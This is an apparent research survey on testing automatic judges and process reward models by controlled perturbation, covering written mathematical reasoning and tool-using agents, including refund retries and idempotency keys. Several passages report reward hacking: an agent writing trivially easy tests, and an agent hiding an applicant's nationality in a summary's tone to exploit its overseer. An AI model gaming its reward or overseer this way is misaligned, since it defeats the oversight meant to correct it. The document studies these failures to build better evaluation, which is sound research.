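# Controlled perturbation tests for judges of tool-using agents: from reasoning steps to actions

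## What does it mean to change a step while holding its true value fixed?

Controlled perturbation tests an automatic judge, which is a model that scores another model's work. The tester changes only one feature of a piece of work and compares the judge's scores for the two versions. The scores should match if the change leaves the work exactly as good as before, and the second score should be lower if the change makes the work worse. Researchers developed these tests on written text, including step-by-step mathematical reasoning, and have since begun to apply them to AI agents, whose steps include actions as well as sentences.

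### Agents, tool calls and judges

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as programs, websites or databases, over several steps. A tool call, or action, is one structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, formats this request as a "tools/call" message. To book a flight, an agent might call a search tool with two cities and a date, read the results, and then call a booking tool with one flight number. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. In its guidance on evaluating agents, the AI company Anthropic includes the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results in this record. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) represents a trajectory as an instruction followed by alternating observations and actions, with a single reward between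 0 and 1 at the end.

A judge is any model that scores a step or a trajectory. Some judges are general-purpose language models with grading instructions in the prompt. Others are reward models, which are trained specifically to output scores. An outcome reward model scores the finished trajectory, while a process reward model scores each step.

Judging individual steps is useful because when an agent fails after forty tool calls, the final result doesn't show which call was to blame, and by then it may be too late to recover. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) backtracked from the end of failed tool-use trajectories and found that 95% were still unrecoverable after one step back, and 76% after four. The model's own tool rankings were a poor substitute for a judge. At 49% of the decision points examined, the tool it ranked higher had a lower success rate than an available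 alternative.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety reason too, which is to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can teach an agent to set up such a hack several steps ahead. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, and it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. *MONA*'s method rewards each action immediately, using an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be for the rest of the task, and gives it no credit for later rewards. Trained this way, the model scored better on held-out tests.

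The agent's reward then depends on the overseer's prediction. The agent no longer gains by preparing a hack for later, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it still has an incentive to influence the source of approval, for instance by making an action look more promising than it is. If the overseer is a language model, training pushes the agent towards any feature the overseer overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw this in mathematical reasoning in *Reward Under Attack*, where 43% of the score a model had gained in training disappeared when they reworded its solutions.

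### The value of a step

A step in a proof is right or wrong. Actions are less obliging. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and recovers at once with the back button, so the mistake costs almost nothing. Their opposite case is an agent that must post a comment and first has to leave the page to log in: it moves away from its target, and the move is essential. What matters in both cases is how the action affects the chance of finishing the task. That chance is the step value:

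Q(h, a) = Pr(the task succeeds | history h, then action a, then policy π to the end)

The history h contains the instruction, the earlier tool calls and their results. The continuation policy π is the agent that takes over after the action. Where a task gives partial credit, the expected final reward replaces the probability. Li and colleagues define the value of a tool call in the same way, but do not specify the continuation policy in their formula.

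The value of a step depends on which agent completes the task after it, so a definition of value should name that agent. A call that returns a table of three hundred rows might be worth 0.9 if a strong agent has to read the table and 0.4 if a weak one does. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training process reward models for reasoning, describes the usual estimate as a measure of what the completing model can achieve from a step, which differs from whether the step is correct. This dependence on the completing model is a defect in a definition of correctness, but not in a definition of value that specifies the model.

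Researchers can't read Q directly from a trajectory, so they estimate it by running the rest of the task many times, starting just after the action. Each run is called a rollout. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) runs N rollouts, counts the M that succeed, and uses M/N as the estimate. If 12 of 20 rollouts succeed, the estimate is 0.6. *ATLaS* (2025) applies this method to agents in an environment by averaging the final reward over the N rollouts. For a tool call, researchers must restore the environment before each rollout, including the parts that the trajectory does not show.

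*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares two ways to label a step. Soft estimation uses the share of rollouts that succeed, while the cruder hard estimation gives a step 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Under the hard rule, 12 successes in 20 and 1 success in 20 both earn a 1. That may be good enough for labelling training data in bulk, but it is useless for a perturbation test, which has to detect when an edit lowers a step's value from 0.6 to 0.3. Even the soft estimate is rough with 20 rollouts. At a result of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be 0.4 or 0.8.

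Rollouts are safer for checking a judge than for replacing it as the source of the agent's reward. Each rollout requires more tool calls and, more seriously, rewarding the agent from rollouts can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a loan-approval task where the agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. When they replaced the overseer's prediction with rollouts by a frozen copy of the decision-maker, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, the frozen model used that signal, and the reward hacking returned. Even for checking a judge, rollouts are only as good as the final success check. If an agent can fool that check, a judge that correctly gives the trick a low score will appear to be wrong.

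### Two kinds of edit and a measure of bias

The logic of the test came from software engineering by way of language processing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) proposed an invariance test, in which an edit keeps the correct label and the model's prediction should stay the same, and a directional expectation test, in which the prediction should change in a certain direction. Both compare the model's predictions before and after the edit, so neither requires knowing the correct label.

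For judges of steps, the counterpart of the invariance test uses a value-preserving edit, which leaves Q unchanged, and the counterpart of the directional test uses a value-changing edit, which moves Q in a known direction. In their work on mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues make a value-preserving edit by rewording "Compute the sum of the first three terms" as an instruction to add the initial three numbers, without changing the sum or the result. They make a value-changing edit by altering the numbers in the question but not the solution, so that the solution no longer answers the question. A good judge's score should barely move after a value-preserving edit and should drop sharply after a value-changing edit of this kind.

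A judge can easily pass either test alone. One that scores every step 0.5 is perfectly invariant, and one that marks down anything unusual will catch many planted errors.

Bias is what the invariance test measures. Write x for the judge's view of a step, x′ for the same view after a value-preserving edit, and J for the judge's score. Then

bias = average of J(x′) − J(x), over pairs with Q(x′) = Q(x)

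*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent condition for judges of written answers: if an edit preserves the facts and the logic, an unbiased judge's expected score does not change. The condition uses the expected score because a judge can score the same input differently on different calls, so a careful test scores each version several times.

In an invented example, an agent handling a refund writes that it will look up the order by its number, then makes the call. The judge scores the step 0.62. The tester rewrites the sentence so that the agent says it is certain this is the right move, and leaves the tool call unchanged. The judge scores the new version 0.71. Rollouts put the value at 0.60 for both versions, so the bias on this item is 0.71 − 0.62 = +0.09. The 0.60 is not part of the subtraction because the test only requires that the value stay the same.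 The gap of 0.02 between the judge's first score and the measured value is ordinary error, and a judge could have a lot of that without being biased towards confident wording.

Editing a step can change its true value because the continuation policy also reads the history. If the history says the agent was certain, the agent may skip a check it would otherwise have made. Two estimates of 0.60 from 20 rollouts each are weak evidence that the value stayed the same. A cleaner design shows the edited sentence only to the judge and gives the continuation policy the original, which makes the two values equal by construction. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with answer quality. Four of their seven types of edit leave the answer unchanged and only attach something to it, such as a note about what earlier reviewers thought. For the two types that reword the prose, they had people rate the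 answers to confirm that the quality had not changed.

The direction of the effect in the refund example is also an assumption. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the effect of adding confident or hesitant phrases to answers without changing their correctness. The five judges, including GPT-4o, are now old models. Most of the judges favored plain answers over confident ones by a small margin, and favored hesitant ones least. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in plain form, 90% with confident phrases and 48% with hesitant ones. For the larger Llama-3-70B, hesitant phrases lowered acceptance by only three percentage points. Human judges relied on correctness and ignored the phrasing.

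A judge that only observes an agent can reasonably use such cues. If Xu and colleagues attach a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, a judge that cannot verify the answer has some reason to lower its score. Across their seven judges, the unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 and 0.94 points on a ten-point scale. Confidence is also evidence if the agent tends to be confident when it is right. This justification is much weaker once the judge's score is the agent's reward, because the agent can easily write a confident sentence, and training will teach it to do so whether or not the action warrants it.

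An average bias near zero can also hide large errors on individual steps, so a test should report the spread across items along with the mean. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents and changed only the filename, which named a person, an AI model or nobody. With 152 repetitions of each combination, the typical shift was 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten, but it reached 0.85 within a single document. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the average difference between files "from Chen" and "from Sergey" was 0.05, but the Chen version scored 0.24 higher on one document and 0.35 lower on another.

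### Why agreement with human labels cannot isolate a bias

The more familiar way to check a judge is to compare its judgments with people's. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), for example, has human labels for how effective each step is in about a thousand tool-use trajectories. Researchers can use such labels to find out how often a judge agrees with people about the steps agents actually take, but not what the judge is responding to.

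Suppose that the confidently worded steps in a labelled set have an average true value of 0.70, against 0.50 for the rest, and that a judge scores them 0.29 higher on average. That is 0.09 more than the true difference. The excess might be a reward for confidence, or equally for something that accompanies confidence in that set, such as shorter reasoning. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, and they can even make a biased judge look accurate. If confident steps are usually good, a judge that considers only the wording, and not the action, will still match the human labels fairly often.

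*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) covers how to estimate a feature's effect on a reward model's score. The tester wants the average treatment effect, which is the average change in score when only that feature changes. The naive estimate is the average score of examples with the feature minus the average score of examples without it. If negative reviews in the data also tend to contain more typos, the naive estimate of the effect of sentiment includes the effect of typos, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

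Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran both kinds of comparison on the same material. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared pool of 200, then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher marks on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 and the other models' sets 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap alone doesn't show favouritism. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that hardly varied their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

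Then they changed only the label. The judges scored the same set 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when it was presented as their "own selection" instead of another language model's work. This held regardless of who had actually chosen the set, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. The apparent bias in the unaltered comparison was mostly a difference in quality, and the judges' response to claims of authorship became clear only when the label was changed.

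Swapping a label is one of the cleanest edits. Rewording is messier, because the language model that does it tends to tidy up other things too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. Their fix is to have the model flip the sentiment, then flip it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have lost their typos, so the effect of the tidying cancels, but it cancels fully only if the model tidies equally in both directions and the judge's reaction to tidiness does not depend on the sentiment. A tester who can change a single field and keep the rest identical does not need either assumption.

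## What have these tests found for written reasoning?

Written reasoning is the easy case because the question and the steps so far are the whole state. A tester can rewrite step 7 of a half-finished proof, delete it or swap it with step 8, then have the continuation policy finish the proof from the new text as many times as the budget allows. Each attempt only generates text, so there is nothing to clean up afterward.

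### Checking that the value stayed the same

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that branches a solution where its value, or chance of success, changes. To find those places, the researchers cut each solution at up to 128 line breaks and estimated the value at each cut by having the model finish the solution 16 times.

One of their cases is a long solution to a geometry problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The researchers marked ten places where the model was least certain of its next words. At six of them, all in the last quarter of the solution, the value was 1.00 before and after the step. The model could have written those steps in many ways, and every way it tried led to the right answer.

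Rewording a step at such a place is fairly safe. The value before a step is the average of the values after it, over all the ways the policy might write the step, so if that value is 1.00, no likely wording does harm. However, a true value of 0.83 would still produce 16 successes in a row one time in twenty, and the argument covers only wordings that the model itself would use. These places are also poor choices for planting errors, because the solution is so nearly settled that an error may not change the outcome.

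Earlier in the same solution, the value moves by as much as 0.25 between neighbouring cuts. One of the largest drops comes where the model copies out six terms of a sum that it has just worked out, and the number of successful completions falls from 14 to 10. If a tester had inserted that list, it would have passed as harmless padding. The drop is less than two standard errors, so sixteen completions are too few to show whether the list really set the model on a worse path or the drop was chance.

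It takes less computation to interrupt the model at each cut, ask for its final answer, and compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before and after a step. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, is a standard measure of how far apart two such distributions are. The probability of the right answer's first token can change by at most √(2D), so if D is 0.005, it can change by at most 0.1. But the answer a model gives when interrupted is a poor guide to the one it would reach if it kept thinking. The researchers used each method to pick ten cuts, rebuilt the value curve from them, and measured the error. On AIME problems, the average error was 4.17 for random cuts, 4.07 for the interruption method and 2.87 for the best possible choice. GPT-5.5, which read the solutions and rated the importance of each step, also had an average error of 4.07.

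### Edits that should not move the score

Rewording alone usually has little effect on the scores that process reward models give. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which people have marked the errors. They scored the original and altered versions with two models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases.

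In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made larger changes and got a less reassuring result. They took 4,687 solutions to 1,000 problems; about half the solutions had a deliberate error in the middle. They then inserted steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordered steps that do not depend on each other, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". These edits should not change the final answer, so a correct solution should stay correct.

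For each edit, the table shows how much the correlation between score and correctness fell, followed by the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| Process reward model | Correlation before edits | Extra steps | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
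| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

Adding confident phrases had little effect. Adding extra steps or reordering them had more, and the perturbation with the most effect differs between models. The RLHFlow model looks the most robust, but its scores were almost unrelated to correctness even before any perturbation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, started from a correlation of 0.340 and never lost more than 0.014 when the researchers simply asked it to judge the steps.

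It is odd that the Qwen model ignores wordiness in one study and rewards extra steps in the other. The likely explanation is how each study turned step scores into a score for the whole solution. Shihab and colleagues analyse the case where the solution's score is the average of its step scores. Adding m steps to a solution of k steps then changes the score by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps)

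Restating something true is an easy way to write a high-scoring step, so restatements can inflate a solution's score when it is the average of its step scores. For example, adding three restatements that score 0.95 each to six steps that average 0.70 raises the solution's score to 0.78. Tiwari and colleagues instead took the Qwen model's lowest step score, which an extra step cannot raise unless it also changes the scores of the other steps.

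The percentages in the table also overstate the bias, because they count small rises, such as from 0.05 to 0.06, and ignore all falls. With extra steps, 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than 10%, but its average score fell by 0.027. That average change is the bias measure from the previous section, and for Math-Shepherd it stays within 0.03 of zero for all three edits, even though individual scores moved a lot in both directions.

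An edit that raises some scores and lowers others can still weaken their correlation with correctness. If it adds random scatter with standard deviation e to scores with standard deviation s, the correlation shrinks by the factor s/√(s² + e²). For random scatter alone to explain Math-Shepherd's fall from 0.381 to 0.229 after reordering, its standard deviation would have to be about a third larger than that of the original scores. The score distributions that Shihab and colleagues plot suggest something worse than random scatter, because after reordering, solutions with errors drift towards higher scores while correct ones stay roughly where they were.

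However, some of the reordered solutions deserved a different score. Three annotators read a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that reordering had broken the reasoning in 11.3% of cases, compared with 3.6% for extra steps and 1.1% for confident phrases. The researchers removed the broken solutions they found, but the annotators did not read most of the set.

### Planted errors and missing steps

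The same kind of model does much worse when its score should fall. When Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with a question it does not answer, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. The Qwen model's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to a different problem may not contain one. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score fell by a full point on some solutions and did not change on many others. The Skywork model's score fell less overall.

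Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, a Qwen process reward model accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data. In PRM800K, a large set of human labels for the steps of model-written mathematics, 73% of the steps are correct although only 14% of the full solutions are, so a model that leans towards "correct" will usually be right. GenPRM-7B was stricter, rejecting 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

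Leniency costs more than strictness when a judge has to pick one solution from many. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is correct, and that the judge accepts every correct candidate and a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that its pick is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.69, the value is 0.38, and more candidates will not raise it. If the judge rejects some correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, the value approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

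To reduce the leniency, Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on pairs of steps that follow the same text, teaching it to score the correct step above the wrong one. It accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%. But most of the training pairs are artificial, with a later step from the same solution moved forward to serve as the "wrong" one. In a quadratic equation, for example, that step might state the root before the working. The step is premature but true, and it can hardly lower a model's chance of reaching the root. These pairs teach the proper order of an argument, which is different from step value.

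Detection rates mean little without a control for false alarms. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had approved every step. A language model replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible one that did not follow, and three older general-purpose models judged whether the new step followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 94.7% of the planted errors, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%. In the same test on the unaltered solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 29.6% of the sound steps, o4-mini 10.4% and GPT-4.1 11.4%. Subtracting each model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate moves DeepSeek-V3.1 from first place to last.

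Finding the error in a complete solution was harder. The judges named the exact step in 56% to 68% of cases, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the clean twins. When they missed, they tended to name an earlier step. In the simpler task, o4-mini caught 93% of swapped numbers but only 81% of errors made by moderately rewriting the sentence. It did best on steps dense with mathematical symbols, which it could check against the preceding text.

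The judges mostly did not penalize missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. At the highest deletion rate, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, gave a reference score of 2.2. A human reference would have been better, since GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges.

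### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the same weakness with a different design. They built 1,001 flawed solutions that all end in the right answer, so a judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers will pass every one. They created the flaws by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question, or having a model write a circular argument.

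The researchers tested three process reward models and Jev, a model that scores a whole solution at once. The four judges gave the correct verdict on 41.6% to 67.8% of these solutions, compared with 69.5% to 93.8% when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They caught 74% to 91% of circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of solutions with a missing step.

General-purpose reasoning models have become better at catching flawed solutions, but they still miss some. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models tested, caught 83.4%. All nine solve the original problems at least 94.7% of the time. A group of 195 people caught 74.5% on an easier subset, and they too were close to chance when a step was missing.

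Sun and colleagues tested four open models by taking flawed solutions that each model had accepted and adding 1 to the final answer. The reasoning was unchanged, but the models now rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the solutions, which shows that their earlier approval had depended heavily on the answer.

Shuffling counts as a flaw in this study, whereas Shihab and colleagues treat reordering as harmless. Both can be right, because they move only steps that do not depend on each other. A judge that ignores order will do well on their test and badly on the shuffling test. To pass both, it has to work out whether a step relies on something that now comes after it.

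### Correct steps and valuable steps

Whether a high score for these flawed solutions is a mistake depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A finished solution with the right answer has a step value of 1, however bad its reasoning. The Skywork model is trained to predict the chance of success, so a high score from it is arguably correct, but the same score is an error if the model is supposed to find the first wrong step.

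The supposedly harmless edits have a similar problem. An edit that keeps the final answer of a finished solution can still change the chance of reaching that answer from a partial solution, because the continuation policy generates the remaining steps from the edited text. An extra check might make it more likely to correct an earlier mistake, and an unusual order might make it more likely to go wrong. The annotators in the *EST-PRM* study confirmed that most of the edited reasoning was still valid, but a model might reach the answer less often from one valid version than from another.

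Completions are also unreliable for labeling steps as correct or incorrect, because the policy can repair a bad step or spoil a good one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares such labels with human labels on PRM800K, using seven models to write the completions. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of the steps. Using a larger model did not help, as agreement was 63.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 65.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Drawing more completions did not help either, because a policy that regularly repairs a certain mistake will keep repairing it.

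Sun and colleagues suspect that process reward models learn to overlook missing and shuffled steps because a strong model can fill the gap and reach the right answer, which earns the faulty step a good label. In the noise study, the researchers had another model look for completions that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and counted those as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. The filter doesn't fix the labels of good steps that the policy follows with errors, because a later failure doesn't show that the earlier step was sound.

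For a test of step value, the filter would be a mistake, because the repaired completions belong in the estimate.

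## Why is value harder to hold fixed when a step acts on an environment?

A half-finished proof contains everything that bears on how it will end, apart from the model that finishes it. An agent's trajectory leaves a lot out. Whether an agent manages to book a flight depends on how many seats remain, what its earlier calls did to the airline's database and whether the payment service is working, and the trajectory shows only as much of this as the tools happened to return. All of it belongs to the state of the environment, s, so the definition of step value needs another term:

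Q(s, h, a) = Pr(the task succeeds | state s, history h, then action a, then policy π to the end)

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses a definition of this kind for agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers stop the agent at a page with several products and estimate the value of clicking each one by letting the agent continue to the end 40 times.

The judge reads h but not s. The best it can do is average over the states that fit what it has read, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

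Q(h, a) = Σ Pr(s | h) × Q(s, h, a)

Actions also change the state s, so a test cannot validly show an edited tool call only to the judge while the continuation policy works from the original. The judge is right to score the call it sees, and that call's value depends on what would happen if the agent made it.

### One equation with two unknowns

For one edit to one step, the change in a judge's score has two parts:

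ΔJ = k·ΔQ + b

Here ΔJ is the change in the score and ΔQ is the change in the true value. The judge's sensitivity to value is k, and its bias b is the part of ΔJ that comes from the edited feature itself, regardless of ΔQ. An ideal judge has k = 1 and b = 0.

Suppose an edit raises a score by 0.12. If the value stayed the same, the judge has a bias of 0.12. If the value also rose by 0.12, the judge may be perfect. But the same score change could come from a judge that registers half the change in value and adds a bias of 0.06 (k = 0.5, b = 0.06), or from one that ignores value and rewards only the edited feature (k = 0, b = 0.12). A tester can't distinguish these judges even if they know that the value rose by 0.12.

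A value-preserving edit solves this by making ΔQ zero, so ΔJ equals the bias, b. Otherwise, the tester must make the same kind of edit on at least two steps where it changes the value by different, known amounts. If the value rises by 0.10 on one step and 0.50 on another, and the score rises by 0.15 and 0.35, then k = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and b = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. This assumes that the judge has the same k and b on both steps and that the tester has measured both changes in value accurately.

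A tester who wrongly assumes that ΔQ is zero will treat all of k·ΔQ + b as bias. This error harms good judges most, because the full change in value counts as bias for an ideal judge, while none of it does for a judge that ignores value. The risk is modest with written reasoning, since rewording a sentence seldom changes the value much. With tool calls, editing a few characters can move the value most of the way from 0 to 1.

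### A refund that times out

Suppose a shop owes a customer one refund. An agent calls the refund tool, but no reply arrives before the timeout. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the refund may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Let p be the probability that the refund went through.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool call's request, its committed change and its effect on the task, which people tend to confuse. The request is what the agent's software sends over the network. The committed change is the lasting alteration the service makes, such as a new ledger entry. The effect on the task, in this case, is that the customer gets the money back once. After a timeout, the trajectory shows only that the agent made a request. Two requests might have led to two committed changes, one or none, and the effect is right only if there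 was exactly one.

If p is the probability that the first refund attempt went through, sending the refund again is worth 1 − p, because the retry succeeds only if the first attempt failed. Stopping and telling the customer that the refund is on its way is worth p. Looking up the refunds on the order first, and retrying only if there are none, succeeds in either case.

An idempotency key also makes the retry safe. The key is a label that the agent's software attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, a service that supports keys returns the original result instead of paying again. If the first refund call had a key, a retry with that key is worth 1, and a retry without it is worth 1 − p. With p = 0.6, adding this one short argument to the retry raises its value from 0.4 to 1.0.

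A tester looking for a bias towards longer calls might well choose such an edit, because an extra identifier looks like clutter. If the judge's score rose from 0.45 to 0.95, the tester would report a bias of 0.50. But the value rose by 0.60, so the score would have risen too little.

A retry must use exactly the same key as the first attempt. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services where calls time out or fail. When every service accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every episode that still had a duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. So changing one character of a key can remove its protection against duplicates, and adding a key to a retry doesn't help if the first call had none.

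How much a key helps also depends on the service. In the *UndoBench* tests, Sah and colleagues attached keys to every call that changed something, but only three of the twelve services used for testing honoured them. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, could usually do these tasks when nothing went wrong. When the service made the change but the reply was lost, they recovered in 33% of the runs they could otherwise complete. After the researchers made all twelve services honour keys, recovery rose to 97%. A key would add nothing in Li's simulation, because repeating a refund there has no further effect.

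The effects of blind retries varied just as much. In the main *UndoBench* study, which used two small Llama models, a rule that resent a call after any error caused duplicates in 53% of trials. On five workflows whose services had no protection against repeats, it caused duplicates in all 400 trials. On a workflow that changed the structure of a database, it caused none, because the database rejected the repeated change. With the commercial models, the same rule led to recovery in 78% of runs if the fault came before the call made its change and in 21% if it came after.

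Keys and checks also have limits. On four workflows where the fault occurred halfway through a change, neither retrying nor using keys led to recovery in any run. Checking first worked in 26% of runs, all on a single workflow. On one of the other workflows, the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind, and Git, the version-control program, could not continue until someone removed it.

Side effects can also occur without retries. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret access key, summarizing them and posting a message to the team's Slack channel. Each of these calls is reasonable in isolation. If a tester pads the Slack message with one more line from the log, however, that line might contain the access key, and nobody can reliably take the message back once it is sent. Similar padding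 in written reasoning would leave a correct solution correct. Because external effects are hard to undo, Chen and colleagues' system holds them until it has checked the whole sequence of steps, whereas it can roll back changes to local files.

### Two worlds behind one transcript

The probability p in the refund example describes what the agent and the judge don't know, since in any actual run the refund has either gone through or not. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this situation into twelve of its tasks, including booking a train, posting invoices and submitting a refund. The first time the agent performs the key operation, the tool replies that the request is "submitted", "pending" or "processing" and that the result is not yet confirmed. Each task runs once in a world where the operation took effect and once in a world where it did not. The researchers confirmed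 that everything the agent could have seen, up to and including that reply, was identical in both worlds.

An agent that retries without checking fails in the first world because it creates a duplicate, and one that finishes without checking fails in the second because the operation never happened. Every task has a tool for looking up the true state, and an agent that uses it can succeed in both worlds.

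The test covered fifteen open-weight models, many of them small. In the 310 episodes where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent looked up the affected operation first in only 63 and retried it first in 12. In the other 235, it did neither successfully, and most of those episodes ended with the agent submitting its work as usual. Agents in those 235 episodes reached the goal in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not. The success rate was well below 100% when the operation had taken effect because many of the agents failed at some other part of the task. Even a strong performer, Gemma 4 31B, completed only 12 of 24 episodes with the ambiguous reply, compared with 11 of the 12 tasks under normal conditions.

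A judge that scores the step straight after the ambiguous reply must give the same score in both worlds, apart from random variation, because it reads the same text. If the agent is about to retry and p is 0.6, the best possible score is 0.4. The true value is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so this score is always wrong by at least 0.4. The error comes from missing information, so no improvement to the judge would remove it. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that a safety monitor cannot reliably decide which history to allow if an acceptable one and an unacceptable one look identical to it.

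It can also mislead the tester, because rollouts need a definite starting state and so measure Q(s, h, a) for only one s. Suppose the tester saves the environment in the world where the refund never went through, then runs the retry with and without the key. Both versions succeed every time, so the tester concludes that the key is a value-preserving edit and that the judge, whose score rose by 0.50, is badly biased. But in the world where the refund did go through, the same edit raises the value from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two worlds, ΔQ is p, and this average is the only fair standard for a judge that can't tell them apart. The tester therefore needs to run rollouts in both worlds and have a reasonable estimate of how often each one occurs.

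Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a general condition for this kind of trouble, which is that two histories produce the same observation and no next action is safe in both. A more capable model can guess which history is more likely, but it can't guarantee the right action in both cases. A tool designer can fix this by revealing the state, for instance with a lookup tool, or by making one action safe in both cases, as an idempotency key does. Wang's experiments changed the tool's interface while keeping the task, the model and the fault the same. When a service completed an operation but its reply got lost, an interface designed to handle repeated requests cut duplicates by an average of 57 percentage points across three models. The value of an action therefore depends on tool behaviour that a tester may not be able to infer from the call.

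A lookup doesn't always return the current state. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that many services keep several copies of their data and update them at different times. An agent that checks immediately after issuing a refund may read an old copy, find no refund and issue it again.

Worse, the request may still be on its way. Li proves that no amount of checking is enough in this case, unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. If the refund request was lost, an agent that completes the task has to resend it at some point, say within ten minutes. If the request is just slow and takes longer than that to go through, the agent has seen exactly the same things by then, so it still resends, and the customer gets two refunds.

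The table gives the value of each next action in the three possible worlds. Success means exactly one refund, and we assume that the agent reads the results of its checks correctly and that the service honours keys.

| Next action | Refund went through | Request was lost | Request is still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retry without the key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
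| Check, then retry if there is no refund | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li's results clearly show the difference between the last two rows. The strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They created duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes where the reply had been lost, but in 56% of episodes where the request was still on its way. A judge that rewards checking would be right in the first group and often wrong in the second, and the two groups of transcripts look the same up to the retry.

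### Damage that shows up later

An action changes the value of a run at once, but the evidence may take many steps to appear. In one example from *Choosing Before Acting*, an agent plans a walking tour from a saved list of sights. It reads the list but makes the mistake of skipping the call that converts the places to map coordinates. Nothing visibly goes wrong at that step. The agent then passes plain place names to the map tools, which return unreliable answers, and it never manages to write a complete route.

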